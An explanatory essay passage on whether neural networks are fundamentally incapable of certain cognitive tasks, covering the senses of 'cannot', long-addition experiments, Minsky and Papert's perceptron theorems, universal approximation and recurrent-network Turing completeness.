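# Are neural networks fundamentally incapable of certain cognitive tasks?

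## What does it mean to say a neural network cannot do something?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function does well on a set of examples. Today's chatbots, translation programs and image generators run on neural networks. For as long as researchers have built them, critics have argued that they can never do some kinds of thinking, such as reasoning about cause and effect or applying a rule to unfamiliar cases. Some of these arguments rest on mathematical proofs, some on experiments with the systems of the time, and many on neither.

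In a 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal, then at the research group AI Impacts, asked whether the chance of human-level AI within twenty years might be below 5%. One possible reason was that current methods are insufficient. Critics saw no clear way to give a network the many priors, or assumptions about the world, that human intelligence relies on. They also doubted that networks could build the causal models that human reasoning uses or handle hierarchical structure, and that anyone could collect enough training data. Bergal said that she lacked the expertise to judge these arguments, and that she did not think the evidence showed current methods to be fundamentally insufficient.

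Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in his weekly Alignment Newsletter that claims of the form "neural nets are fundamentally incapable of X" are almost always false. He argued that recurrent networks (a type described below) are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that a computer can. A reader objected that this fails once a network stores its numbers in finitely many bits. Shah thought the real question was whether anyone can find the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, that would amount to causal reasoning. He conceded that this might be very hard, since networks find the simplest way of doing a task, which usually involves no general reasoning. He hoped that training on more and more varied tasks would overcome this, and saw OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as the latest step, but allowed that computing power might run out first.

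Whether Shah's reply defeats the arguments that Bergal reported depends on what "cannot" means, and that takes some acquaintance with how networks work.

### How a network computes and how it learns

The basic part of a network is the unit. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b* (which is adjustable too, and counts as a weight), and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

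$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units sit in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The architecture is the fixed plan of units, layers and connections. It does not specify the weights, and choosing a value for every weight gives one particular network.

Parity is a small example. The parity function equals 1 when the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. With two bits it is called XOR, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two units and an output are enough to compute XOR. Let $h_1 = f(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = f(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and let the output be $h_1 - 2h_2$. Two 0s give 0, a single 1 gives 1, and two 1s give 2 − 2 = 0. If the weight on $h_2$ is 0 instead of −2, the same architecture computes the number of 1s.

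That network is feedforward, meaning its input has a fixed size and passes through the layers once. A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and feeds its last result back in along with the next item. The XOR network can be made recurrent without new weights. If $x_1$ is the previous output (0 at the start) and $x_2$ is the next bit, the output is the parity of all the bits read so far.

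Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and process all the tokens in parallel. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions into each position, in proportions that depend on the text. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. A language model does one forward pass for each token it generates. The program running the model then appends the new token to the text and feeds the longer text back in.

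The model can therefore use its own output as scratch paper. In a 2026 course at the University of Illinois, students build a tiny model that adds numbers in two ways. Given 82 + 78, it either gives 160 straight away or first writes that 2 + 8 is 10, carry 1, and then that 8 + 7 + 1 is 16. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, and they can greatly improve accuracy. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right when it reasoned as much as possible before answering, and 76.6% with minimal reasoning.

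Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. Training usually starts from random weights and measures how wrong the outputs are on some examples, a number *L* that goes by the name of loss. Calculus gives the slope of *L* with respect to each weight, and each weight then moves a small step downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the size of the step. Repeating this step is called gradient descent. It uses only the slope at the current weights, so it may never reach a good setting of the weights, even if one exists.

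Even when the loss falls to zero, many settings of the weights may fit the examples equally well but give different outputs everywhere else. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of these solutions over others. Both the architecture and the training method contribute to it. A prior is what a learner assumes or knows about a task before it sees the task's data. For example, a child who starts on column addition can already count, and a language model given a new task starts with weights already trained on text.

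### Five claims in one word

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) observed that the meaning of "can" depends on which facts one holds fixed. He imagined Tim, who travels back in time and lies in wait with a rifle in 1921 to shoot his grandfather. Tim can kill him, given his aim and his weapon, but not given that the grandfather died in 1957. Another of Lewis's examples fits networks better. Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that he, unlike an ape, had the larynx and nervous system for it, but he could not in the sense that he didn't know the language.

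Someone who says that a neural network cannot do X may likewise be making any of five claims:

- No setting of the weights would make the architecture do X.
- Suitable weights exist, but training does not find them with a feasible amount of data and computation.
- The available data do not determine the right answer, so no learner could work it out from them alone.
- Present systems fail at X when people test them.
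- The system does X, but lacks some inner property, such as understanding.

The claim about weights is meaningful only for a specified architecture. Zhao (2026) formalizes this in *Why Code, Why Now* by saying that a problem is expressible in a class of functions if at least one member of the class gives the right answer on every input. If the class includes all functions, every problem is expressible, even those no computer can solve. Learnability is a stricter requirement. In the standard definition, a single learning procedure must reach a low error, with high probability, from a manageable number of examples, for every target in a given collection and every distribution of examples. The AES cipher is expressible by a network, since anyone who has the key can compute it quickly and the key could be built into the network's weights. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, Zhao notes,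 no efficient procedure can learn the cipher from pairs of plain and encrypted text.

Shah's reply is a strong answer to the claim about weights, if "neural nets" means networks in general, with no limit on size or running time. It does not address the other claims, as his own concession makes clear. Much of what Bergal reported was not about weights. The worry that nobody sees how to put human priors into a network is about engineering and training, and the worry that nobody could gather enough examples is about data. Bergal grouped all of these under "fundamentally" insufficient and kept a separate heading for methods that could work but prove too difficult in practice, so even "fundamentally" covers more than one claim.

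### One example: adding long numbers

Take the addition of two long whole numbers, which children learn as a routine of columns and carries.

Suitable weights exist. *Position Coupling* (2024) contains a proof that a transformer with a single layer and two attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel) can add numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where *d*, at least 21, is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. With *d* = 37 that already means 1,022 digits. The construction gets some help from its input format, in which digits of the same column carry the same position label. It also has a ceiling for every *d*, so it does not supply one network for all lengths. Much smaller cases exist as working code. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers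 with at least 99% accuracy, and by April 2026 one entrant had set ten weights by hand and scored 100%.

Whether training finds such weights depends on how the network is trained. In the same contest, the smallest network trained with a general-purpose method had 62 weights. This does not prove that training could never find a smaller one. It is harder to train a network to add numbers longer than those in its training examples. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition with the digits in reverse order failed on sums longer than those they had trained on. Training on longer examples of related tasks helped them handle longer sums, though the outcome varied noticeably with the random seed. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes ordinary transformers as struggling to extend binary addition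 to greater lengths unless the input includes explicit hints about each digit's position.

The claim about data is strictly true of addition, but it isn't specific to networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a puzzle from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Kripke defined "quaddition" as a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only worked with smaller numbers has seen nothing that distinguishes the two functions. Kripke was asking what a speaker means by "plus", but the example also applies to learning. One sum of larger numbers would rule out quaddition, but a similar function with a higher threshold would still fit. Zhao makes the general point that infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of data and diverge beyond it. People settle on addition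 with the help of a teacher and a preference for simple rules, and a network needs an inductive bias that serves the same purpose. A network that trains on twenty-digit sums and then gets a thirty-digit one wrong has generalised in a way that is consistent with its data but that nobody wanted.

Claims about present systems go out of date fastest. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (February 2026) tested leading models from 2024 and 2025 on adding two random numbers. They gave a hundred problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told the models to write just the answer. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model that could not run code. Some of the errors had a mundane cause. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three and did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, and most of its mistakes came from misaligning the columns. Bie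 and colleagues thought that scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem, and that reliable addition without tools would need new designs, data and training strategies.

At the end of October, Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*, 2026) gave newer models twenty sums at each of five lengths and let them reason before answering. The table shows how many sums each model got exactly right.

| System | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
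|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Alibaba) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B with adapter and runtime | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The three large models made no mistakes up to 100 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors on longer sums, and each was a finished answer that looked like its correct ones. The February and October tests used different instructions as well as different models, so comparing them does not show how much of the gain came from better weights and how much from written steps. Still, on this task, the claim that "a neural network cannot do it" is false of the weights, true of some training but not all, true of the data taken alone, and now nearly false of the best systems.

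### Architecture, network, system

The last two rows of the table concern the same small model. As released, it got none of the hundred sums right. Mohsenvand then added an adapter, a set of extra weights equal to 1.2% of the model, and trained it on the single steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic. He also wrote a runtime, an ordinary program that shows the network three cells of a sheet at a time, writes down the digit and carry the network returns, and moves on. With both, the model got all hundred sums right. Both changes mattered. Without the adapter, the model got only 12 of the 2,446 possible steps right, so the runtime alone would not have been enough.

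The question "Can this model add long numbers?" has no single answer because "model" may refer to the architecture, one trained network, or a whole system (a trained network with its memory, its tools and the program that feeds it text). In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. A critic can fairly reply that the network did not do the adding. The result therefore refutes the claim that the system cannot add long numbers, but it does not refute the same claim about the network.

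Mohsenvand's proofs also show what testing can establish. Each step in his system depends only on the three cells in view, so checking all 2,446 steps is enough to verify sums of any length, provided the runtime works correctly. When a step can also use earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, he proved that no finite set of tests is enough, because for any such set some network passes every test but makes an error on a longer run. A model that adds perfectly up to 100 digits may still fail on longer sums, and a model's failure at 300 digits doesn't show that no network could add at every length.

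### What critics said was missing

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, which Robert Long and Bergal compiled in 2019, collects published arguments like the complaints that Bergal passed on. Long and Bergal deliberately left out the claim about inner properties. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine might behave intelligently and still lack real understanding or intelligence. Long and Bergal sided with the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that systems with human-level outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. Someone who says that a system performs a task without understanding it has granted the performance, so theorems and experiments about performance cannot settle whether it understands. That question can be treated separately from the other four.

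The list names six capacities that critics thought current methods would struggle to produce, and it cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for all six. Brenden Lake and colleagues, and Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern mathematics of causation, also made the criticism about causal models. The criticism about compositionality, the ability to build and understand new combinations of familiar parts, goes back to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. The other four capacities are abstract rules as opposed to statistical patterns, hierarchical structure such as that of language, the transfer of lessons from one task to another, and common sense, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks also raised. Marcus also argued more broadly that intelligence needs innate knowledge which nobody can feasibly build in or train in, and that training to human level would take more data than anyone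 can get.

Long and Bergal cited these works whether or not their authors had concluded that current methods would fail, and the originals are often worded more loosely than "fundamentally incapable" suggests. In a section heading of his 2018 critique, for example, Marcus wrote that deep learning "thus far cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation". This combines a claim about the systems of 2018 ("thus far") with a claim about the nature of such networks ("inherently"), and evidence for the first is not yet evidence for the second.

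## What did the first impossibility proofs about neural networks show?

Decades before Marcus, the neural network critics Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969) proved in *Perceptrons* that the perceptron, a simple kind of network, cannot do certain easy-looking tasks, whatever its weights. Many people took this to mean that neural networks in general were a dead end.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

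The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. His Mark I machine had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units and 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 sensors, through fixed random connections, and gave a 1 or a 0. Only the weights from the association units to the outputs could change. In its simplest form, the learning rule was

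$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + (t - y)\,a_j$$

where *t* is the correct answer, *y* the machine's answer and $a_j$ the output of association unit *j*. The weights change only after a mistake. Rosenblatt's group proved that if any setting of these weights does the task, the rule will find one after finitely many corrections. Minsky and Papert were unimpressed, since trying every setting in turn would also succeed eventually. But the theorem did mean that, time aside, the limits of a perceptron were the limits of what its weights could represent.

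Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes what people expected of the perceptron. At a Navy press event in July 1958, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and answered correctly 97 times out of 100. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later likened the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had himself predicted perceptrons that would recognise people and call out their names.

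His technical writing was more sober. He explained that the simple perceptron grouped shapes by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could not apply what it had learned about a square on the left to a square on the right. In 1962 he listed fifteen open problems. The two he found most baffling were separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations between shapes.

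### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

A threshold unit gives 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, its two weights and its threshold θ would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each input:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0) \text{ must give } 0: &\quad 0 \le \theta \\
(1,0) \text{ must give } 1: &\quad w_1 > \theta \\
(0,1) \text{ must give } 1: &\quad w_2 > \theta \\
(1,1) \text{ must give } 0: &\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
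\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$. This contradicts the last line, so no weights satisfy all the inequalities.

A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, all except XOR and its opposite. With four bits, it can compute only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions, and the share keeps shrinking as bits are added.

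Adding one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) fixes this, as in the small XOR network described earlier. For example, with threshold units, $h_1$ fires if $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$, $h_2$ fires if $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$, and the output fires if $h_1 - h_2 > 0.5$.

The same trick works for the parity of *n* bits. The network has *n* hidden units, where unit *k* fires if at least *k* of the bits are 1, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1. Each hidden unit must take every bit as input, which Minsky and Papert's theorems don't allow.

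### Parity and the order of a predicate

Minsky and Papert did not study a single unit. Their perceptron looks at a figure *X*, which is a set of black points on a retina, and answers a yes-or-no question about it, called a predicate. It first computes many partial predicates φ, each of which depends on only some of the points, and then takes a weighted vote:

$$\psi(X) = 1 \iff \sum_{\varphi} \alpha_\varphi\, \varphi(X) > \theta$$

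The order of a predicate ψ is the smallest *k* for which this can work when no φ depends on more than *k* points. The φs can be as numerous and complicated as needed, and the weights can be arbitrarily large. Minsky and Papert (1967) noted in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that XOR has order 2, because a φ that depends on both points can compute their product, and $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is XOR. Convexity has order at most 3, because it is enough to check that the midpoint of each pair of black points is also black.

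Parity on *n* points has order *n*, the highest possible, so at least one φ must depend on every point of the retina. The proof assumes that some perceptron computes parity with φs that each depend on at most *k* points.

Any yes-or-no function of *k* bits can be rewritten as a weighted sum of products of at most *k* bits, as with XOR above, so we may assume that every φ is such a product. Shuffling the points does not change how many are black. The perceptron therefore has to answer correctly for every shuffled version of a figure, and averaging its weights over all possible shuffles gives another correct perceptron, in which all products of *j* bits share one weight $\beta_j$. In a figure with *m* black points, exactly $\binom{m}{j}$ of those products equal 1. The total vote therefore depends only on *m*:

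$$P(m) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \beta_j \binom{m}{j}$$

This is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. It must be above θ when *m* is odd and not above θ when *m* is even, so it must cross θ *n* times between *m* = 0 and *m* = *n*. (If it equals θ at some even *m*, raising θ slightly puts the polynomial below it there.) A polynomial of degree at most *k* can cross θ at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*.

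The theorem applies directly to the Mark I. Each of its association units received input from at most 40 of the retina's 400 points, so no setting of its weights could have computed the parity of the whole retina.

### Why connectedness has no finite order

A figure is connected if one can get from any black square to any other by stepping between black squares that share an edge. Minsky and Papert first considered perceptrons in which each φ sees only a small region. Take a long figure in two separate pieces, drawn so that a change at the left end joins the pieces, a change at the right end also joins them, and both changes together leave the figure in two pieces again. No φ sees both ends, so the left change adds some amount *a* to the vote and the right change adds some amount *b*, whether or not the other change happens. If the vote starts at *S*, the perceptron needs

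$$S \le \theta, \quad S + a > \theta, \quad S + b > \theta, \quad S + a + b \le \theta$$

and this is impossible for the same reason as XOR.

This argument doesn't apply to a φ whose *k* points can be anywhere on the retina, so the result about order needs a different proof. That proof uses a grid of 2*m* + 1 rows, each with 4*m*² squares, in which every odd-numbered row is black. The figure is connected exactly when each of the *m* even-numbered rows contains at least one black square.

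Averaging as before, but shuffling only within each row, turns the vote into a polynomial of degree at most *k* in $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the numbers of black squares in those rows. This polynomial must lie above θ exactly when no $t_i$ is zero. Setting $t_i = (s - (2i-1))^2$ leaves one row empty when *s* is 1, 3, …, 2*m* − 1, and none empty when *s* is 0, 2, …, 2*m*. The vote is now a polynomial in *s* of degree at most 2*k* that crosses the threshold 2*m* times, so *k* is at least *m*. A bigger retina allows a bigger *m*, so no fixed *k* is enough for retinas of every size. On a retina of 100 by 100 points whose edges wrap around, Minsky and Papert put the requirement at many hundreds of points for each φ.

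A step-by-step procedure does far better. In their 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert showed that a Turing machine can check connectedness in a picture of $n$ points with little more than $2\log_2 n$ tape squares of working memory, or about 40 squares for a million points.

All these proofs are about what weights can represent, and none involves learning. They require a correct answer on every figure. They also assume that the machine has no loops, ends in a single weighted vote, and limits what each φ can take as input. Minsky and Papert were open about that last restriction: "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory". Without it, a single φ could compute the answer by itself.

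The mathematician David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in a 1970 review that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. That is a fair reply if the aim is to model human vision, but it doesn't refute the theorems. His more serious objection was that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the finished structure, while perceptron researchers had seen it as a first step.

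### What Minsky and Papert said about more layers

By 1961 researchers knew that networks with more layers could represent any logical function, but they did not know how to train such networks. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could train a first layer if the second was fixed, but found no general rule for training both. Widrow described the effort to Olazaran in roughly these words: "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded."

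Minsky and Papert also knew about the extra power. Their 1967 paper discusses a two-layer machine proposed by Augusto Gamba, whose φs are threshold units that can take input from the whole retina. This machine computes parity easily, but they thought it would still need an exponential number of units to compute connectedness.

Near the end of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert turned to multilayer networks in general. They listed the simple perceptron's attractions, including its linearity and its learning theorem, and saw "no reason to suppose that any of these virtues carry over". They presented their view as a guess, calling it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a deep reason why no interesting learning theorem existed.

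The answer that came in the 1980s was backpropagation. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so a small change to a hidden unit's weights usually changes nothing, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Backpropagation works with smooth units instead, for example $s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out each weight's effect on the loss. Take one hidden layer with outputs $h_j = s(z_j)$, a final output $y = s(z)$, and the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$. If $w_j$ is the weight from hidden unit *j* to the output, and $v_{ji}$ the weight from input *i* to hidden unit *j*, then

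$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \delta\, h_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{ji}} = \delta\, w_j\, s'(z_j)\, x_i, \qquad \text{where } \delta = (y-t)\,s'(z)$$

The error signal δ passes backwards through $w_j$ to determine how much each hidden unit contributed to the error, and the same step can be repeated through any number of layers. Several people had found versions of the method earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. The method turned out to be very useful, even though gradient descent can get stuck at a poor setting and so lacks the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for.

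Minsky and Papert did not concede. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) pointed to a new-wave network that learned XOR after 2,232 training steps, and asked whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. In a chapter added to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, he and Minsky suggested that the new theories might rest on "quicksand". The demonstrations were toy problems. Papert thought that networks "scale very badly", and nobody had an analysis showing that they would still perform at realistic sizes.

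This was a reasonable description of the evidence in 1988, but it was wrong as a forecast. Engineers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of weights, and larger networks have generally done better, although parity over many bits is still hard to learn by gradient descent.

### Did the book cause the fall in funding?

In the usual story, *Perceptrons* halted neural network research for more than a decade. Minsky encouraged this story, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the period, also remembered Minsky and Papert's hostility as damaging. Papert admitted to "some hostility" in the work and said that he and Minsky had thought money was being wasted on networks, but he denied that they had set out to kill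 the field. He said that more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do, and that the culture of AI had turned the book into a proof that networks were universally bad.

Neural network research was already losing people and money before *Perceptrons* came out, which makes it harder to blame the book for the decline. Olazaran found that Widrow's group had moved to adaptive filters and antennas by the mid-1960s. At about the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network machine and switched to robotics. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at the Office of Naval Research, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Growth in US science funding slowed from about 1965, and Congress then told the Pentagon to support only research of direct military relevance. A colleague of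 Rosenblatt's blamed that rule for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants.

Still, Minsky had been making his case in public since the late 1950s, so his arguments could have done harm before the book existed. Olazaran thinks they did, and describes the book as the last push. In a 1996 article, he argued that people came to see the debate as a defeat for all neural networks because of the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach that programs computers with explicit symbols and rules. He relies heavily on interviews conducted two decades after the events with people who had taken sides. That evidence is good enough to show that the decline began before 1969, but not how much sooner funding would have returned without the book.

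Léon Bottou (2017), who wrote the *Foreword* to a later reissue, considers this the wrong question and finds it more interesting to ask what Minsky and Papert understood that network researchers had missed. One answer is that they asked which tasks a given machine can do and what resources it needs to do them. Their 1969 theorems still hold, and a perceptron whose φs each depend on only part of the retina still cannot compute the retina's parity. The extension of these limits to deeper networks failed. It had no proof, and the best evidence for it was that nobody yet knew how to train such networks.

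## Can a neural network compute anything a computer can?

Minsky and Papert's theorems do not cover networks in which each hidden unit can take in the whole input. By the late 1980s such networks were doing well on a wide range of tasks. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* whether these successes reflected some general ability or were "merely flukes". They proved that a network with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate practically any function. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. Shah's claim that recurrent networks are Turing-complete rests on this result.

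Both theorems are about which weights exist, and their conditions significantly affect what critics and defenders of neural networks can conclude from them.

### The universal approximation theorem

The first result goes by the name of the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a version of it independently, and his is the easiest to state. Let *g* be a continuous function of *n* variables, each between 0 and 1. Let σ be any continuous function that tends to 0 for very negative inputs and to 1 for very positive ones. Then for every such *g* and every error ε > 0, there are a number of units *N* and weights $\alpha_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ such that the network

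$$\hat g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

satisfies $|\hat g(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$ at every point *x* of the domain.

The network is chosen after the function and the error, so *N* may depend on both. There need not be one network that works for every function, or even one that approximates a single function to every accuracy.

Hornik and colleagues allowed any closed and bounded domain and let σ jump, as a threshold unit does. They also proved a weaker guarantee for discontinuous functions. Given a probability distribution over the inputs, the error stays below ε except on inputs whose total probability is less than ε. Hornik (1991) then showed that any σ works if it is continuous, bounded and not constant.

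A small example with one input and threshold units shows how such an approximation can work. Let $g(x) = x^2$ for *x* between 0 and 1, and allow an error of 0.1. The function reaches 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at *x* ≈ 0.447, 0.632, 0.775 and 0.894. Put a hidden unit at each of these four places, so that it gives 1 once *x* has passed it and 0 before, and let the output be

$$\hat g(x) = 0.1 + 0.2\,(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4)$$

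A fifth unit that always fires can supply the constant. At *x* = 0.7, the first two units fire and the output is 0.5, while the true value is 0.49. On each stair, the output is the midpoint of the range that $x^2$ covers there, so the error never exceeds 0.1. Replacing the jumps with steep smooth curves barely changes the maximum error. Reducing it to 0.01 requires 49 jumps, and reducing it to 0.001 requires 499.

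### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no useful limit on *N*. With ten inputs instead of one, cutting each input's range into 50 intervals produces 50¹⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁷, and a network that treats every cell separately needs at least that many units. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms", but his proof doesn't give a number because it works by contradiction and never constructs a network. If the sums could not approximate some continuous function, it would be possible to assign positive and negative weights to the points of the domain, not all zero, so that every possible unit averaged out to zero. Cybenko proved that no such weights exist.

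Hornik and colleagues did give a count for one case, a finite set of inputs. They showed that *n* hidden units are enough to reproduce any function exactly on *n* inputs, in effect by acting as a lookup table. For the parity of 20 bits, that means 2²⁰ units, about a million, whereas the network with alternating weights described earlier needs 20. The theorem holds for every function because it doesn't rely on any pattern in the function.

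The theorem also does not cover inputs outside the domain. At *x* = 2, all four steps of the staircase are active and the output is 0.9 instead of 4. At *x* = 10, the output is still 0.9 instead of 100. Adding units can widen the range where the approximation works, but it will still fail for large enough *x*, because a finite sum of bounded units is bounded and $x^2$ is not.

This is a problem for applying the theorem to language, because sentences have no maximum length. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman wrote in 1989, based on the theorem of Hornik and colleagues, that multilayer networks were, put simplistically, "effectively Turing machines". In a reply, *Are multilayer feedforward networks effectively Turing Machines?*, the psycholinguist Levelt (1990) explains why that doesn't follow. Levelt takes a vocabulary of four words (John, Peter, went, and) and numbers all the strings they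 can form, shorter strings first. "John went" is string 7, "Peter went" is string 10 and "John and Peter went" is string 86. The network gets a string's number and should answer 1 if the string is grammatical and 0 if it isn't.

This domain is infinite, so the version of the theorem with probabilities applies, and the probabilities of all the strings must add up to a finite total. Levelt gave string *x* the weight $(1/2)^x$, so all the strings after the tenth have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, which is less than 0.001. A network that judges the first ten strings correctly and gets every other string wrong therefore counts as an approximation with an error below 0.001. If sentences at every depth of nesting count equally, the weights add up to infinity and the theorem no longer applies.

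The theorem also doesn't provide a method for finding the weights. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. That is correct, but inadequate learning includes cases where gradient descent fails to find weights that exist. The early papers were sometimes unclear about this. Hornik wrote in 1991 that continuous mappings "can be learned", but he had proved only that suitable networks exist.

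### Turning an algorithm into a network

A lookup table is a poor way to do most tasks, and a better bound on network size should take account of how hard the function is to compute. Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) proved such a bound in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*. They start from a circuit, a fixed arrangement of elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers, with no loops. They replace each operation with a small block of units that approximates it, and keep the wiring. If the circuit computes a function to within ε for all inputs between −1 and 1, the resulting network computes it to within 2ε. They also bound the network's depth, width and number of non-zero weights in terms of the circuit's size. The result covers most feedforward architectures in practical use, including transformers, as long as the network has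 at least one nonlinear function that is not made up of straight pieces.

For circuits that only add and multiply, these bounds do not grow at all as ε shrinks. So $x^2$, which is a single multiplication, needs a fixed number of units however small the error. That may seem odd next to the staircase and its 499 steps. One way to do it uses the smooth unit $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and a small number *h*:

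$$x^2 \approx \frac{s(1+hx) + s(1-hx) - 2s(1)}{h^2\, s''(1)}$$

The two units curve slightly, and adding them cancels everything except the curvature, which is proportional to $x^2$. With *h* = 0.1 the error between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.001, so two units and a constant can replace 499 steps. But the output weights are now about −1,100, and they grow as $1/h^2$. These large weights magnify any error in a unit's output, so each output has to be right to about one part in a million. The smaller network therefore needs more precise numbers. Kratsios and colleagues leave the precision of the weights and the training time out of their count.

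Their main example is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *k* points. The older theory, using only the fact that the answers change smoothly with the distances, gives a neural network whose size grows like $\varepsilon^{-ck^2}$ for some constant *c*. The usual algorithm needs about $k^3$ additions and comparisons, and compiling it gives a neural network whose size, for fixed *k*, grows roughly with log(1/ε).

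Hard problems remain hard for neural networks, though. The standard exact method for finding the shortest tour through *k* cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, takes about $k^2 2^k$ operations, or around a trillion for 30 cities. A network compiled from a circuit for this method is correspondingly enormous. Kratsios and colleagues treat the ability to approximate functions as a baseline that nearly all architectures share, and suggest comparing architectures on properties such as inductive bias and how well training works.

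### A Turing machine built from units

A feedforward network does a fixed amount of work on an input of fixed size, whereas a computer program can loop for as long as it needs. The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine. It has a finite control, which is a table of states and rules, and a tape without end on which it reads and writes one cell at a time. To imitate it, Siegelmann and Sontag used a recurrent network of *N* units that all update together:

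$$x(t+1) = \sigma\big(A\,x(t) + b\,u(t) + c\big), \qquad
\sigma(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < 0 \\ z & 0 \le z \le 1 \\ 1 & z > 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $x(t)$ lists the values of the units at time *t*, $u(t)$ is the current input, and *A*, *b* and *c* hold the weights, which are fixed fractions. The function σ, called saturated-linear, leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets negative numbers to 0, and sets numbers above 1 to 1.

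The number of units stays the same for inputs of every length, so Siegelmann and Sontag stored the unlimited tape in the digits of the units' values. The function σ can output any fraction between 0 and 1, and a fraction can have any number of digits. Threshold units couldn't store the tape, since *N* units that are each 0 or 1 have only $2^N$ joint states.

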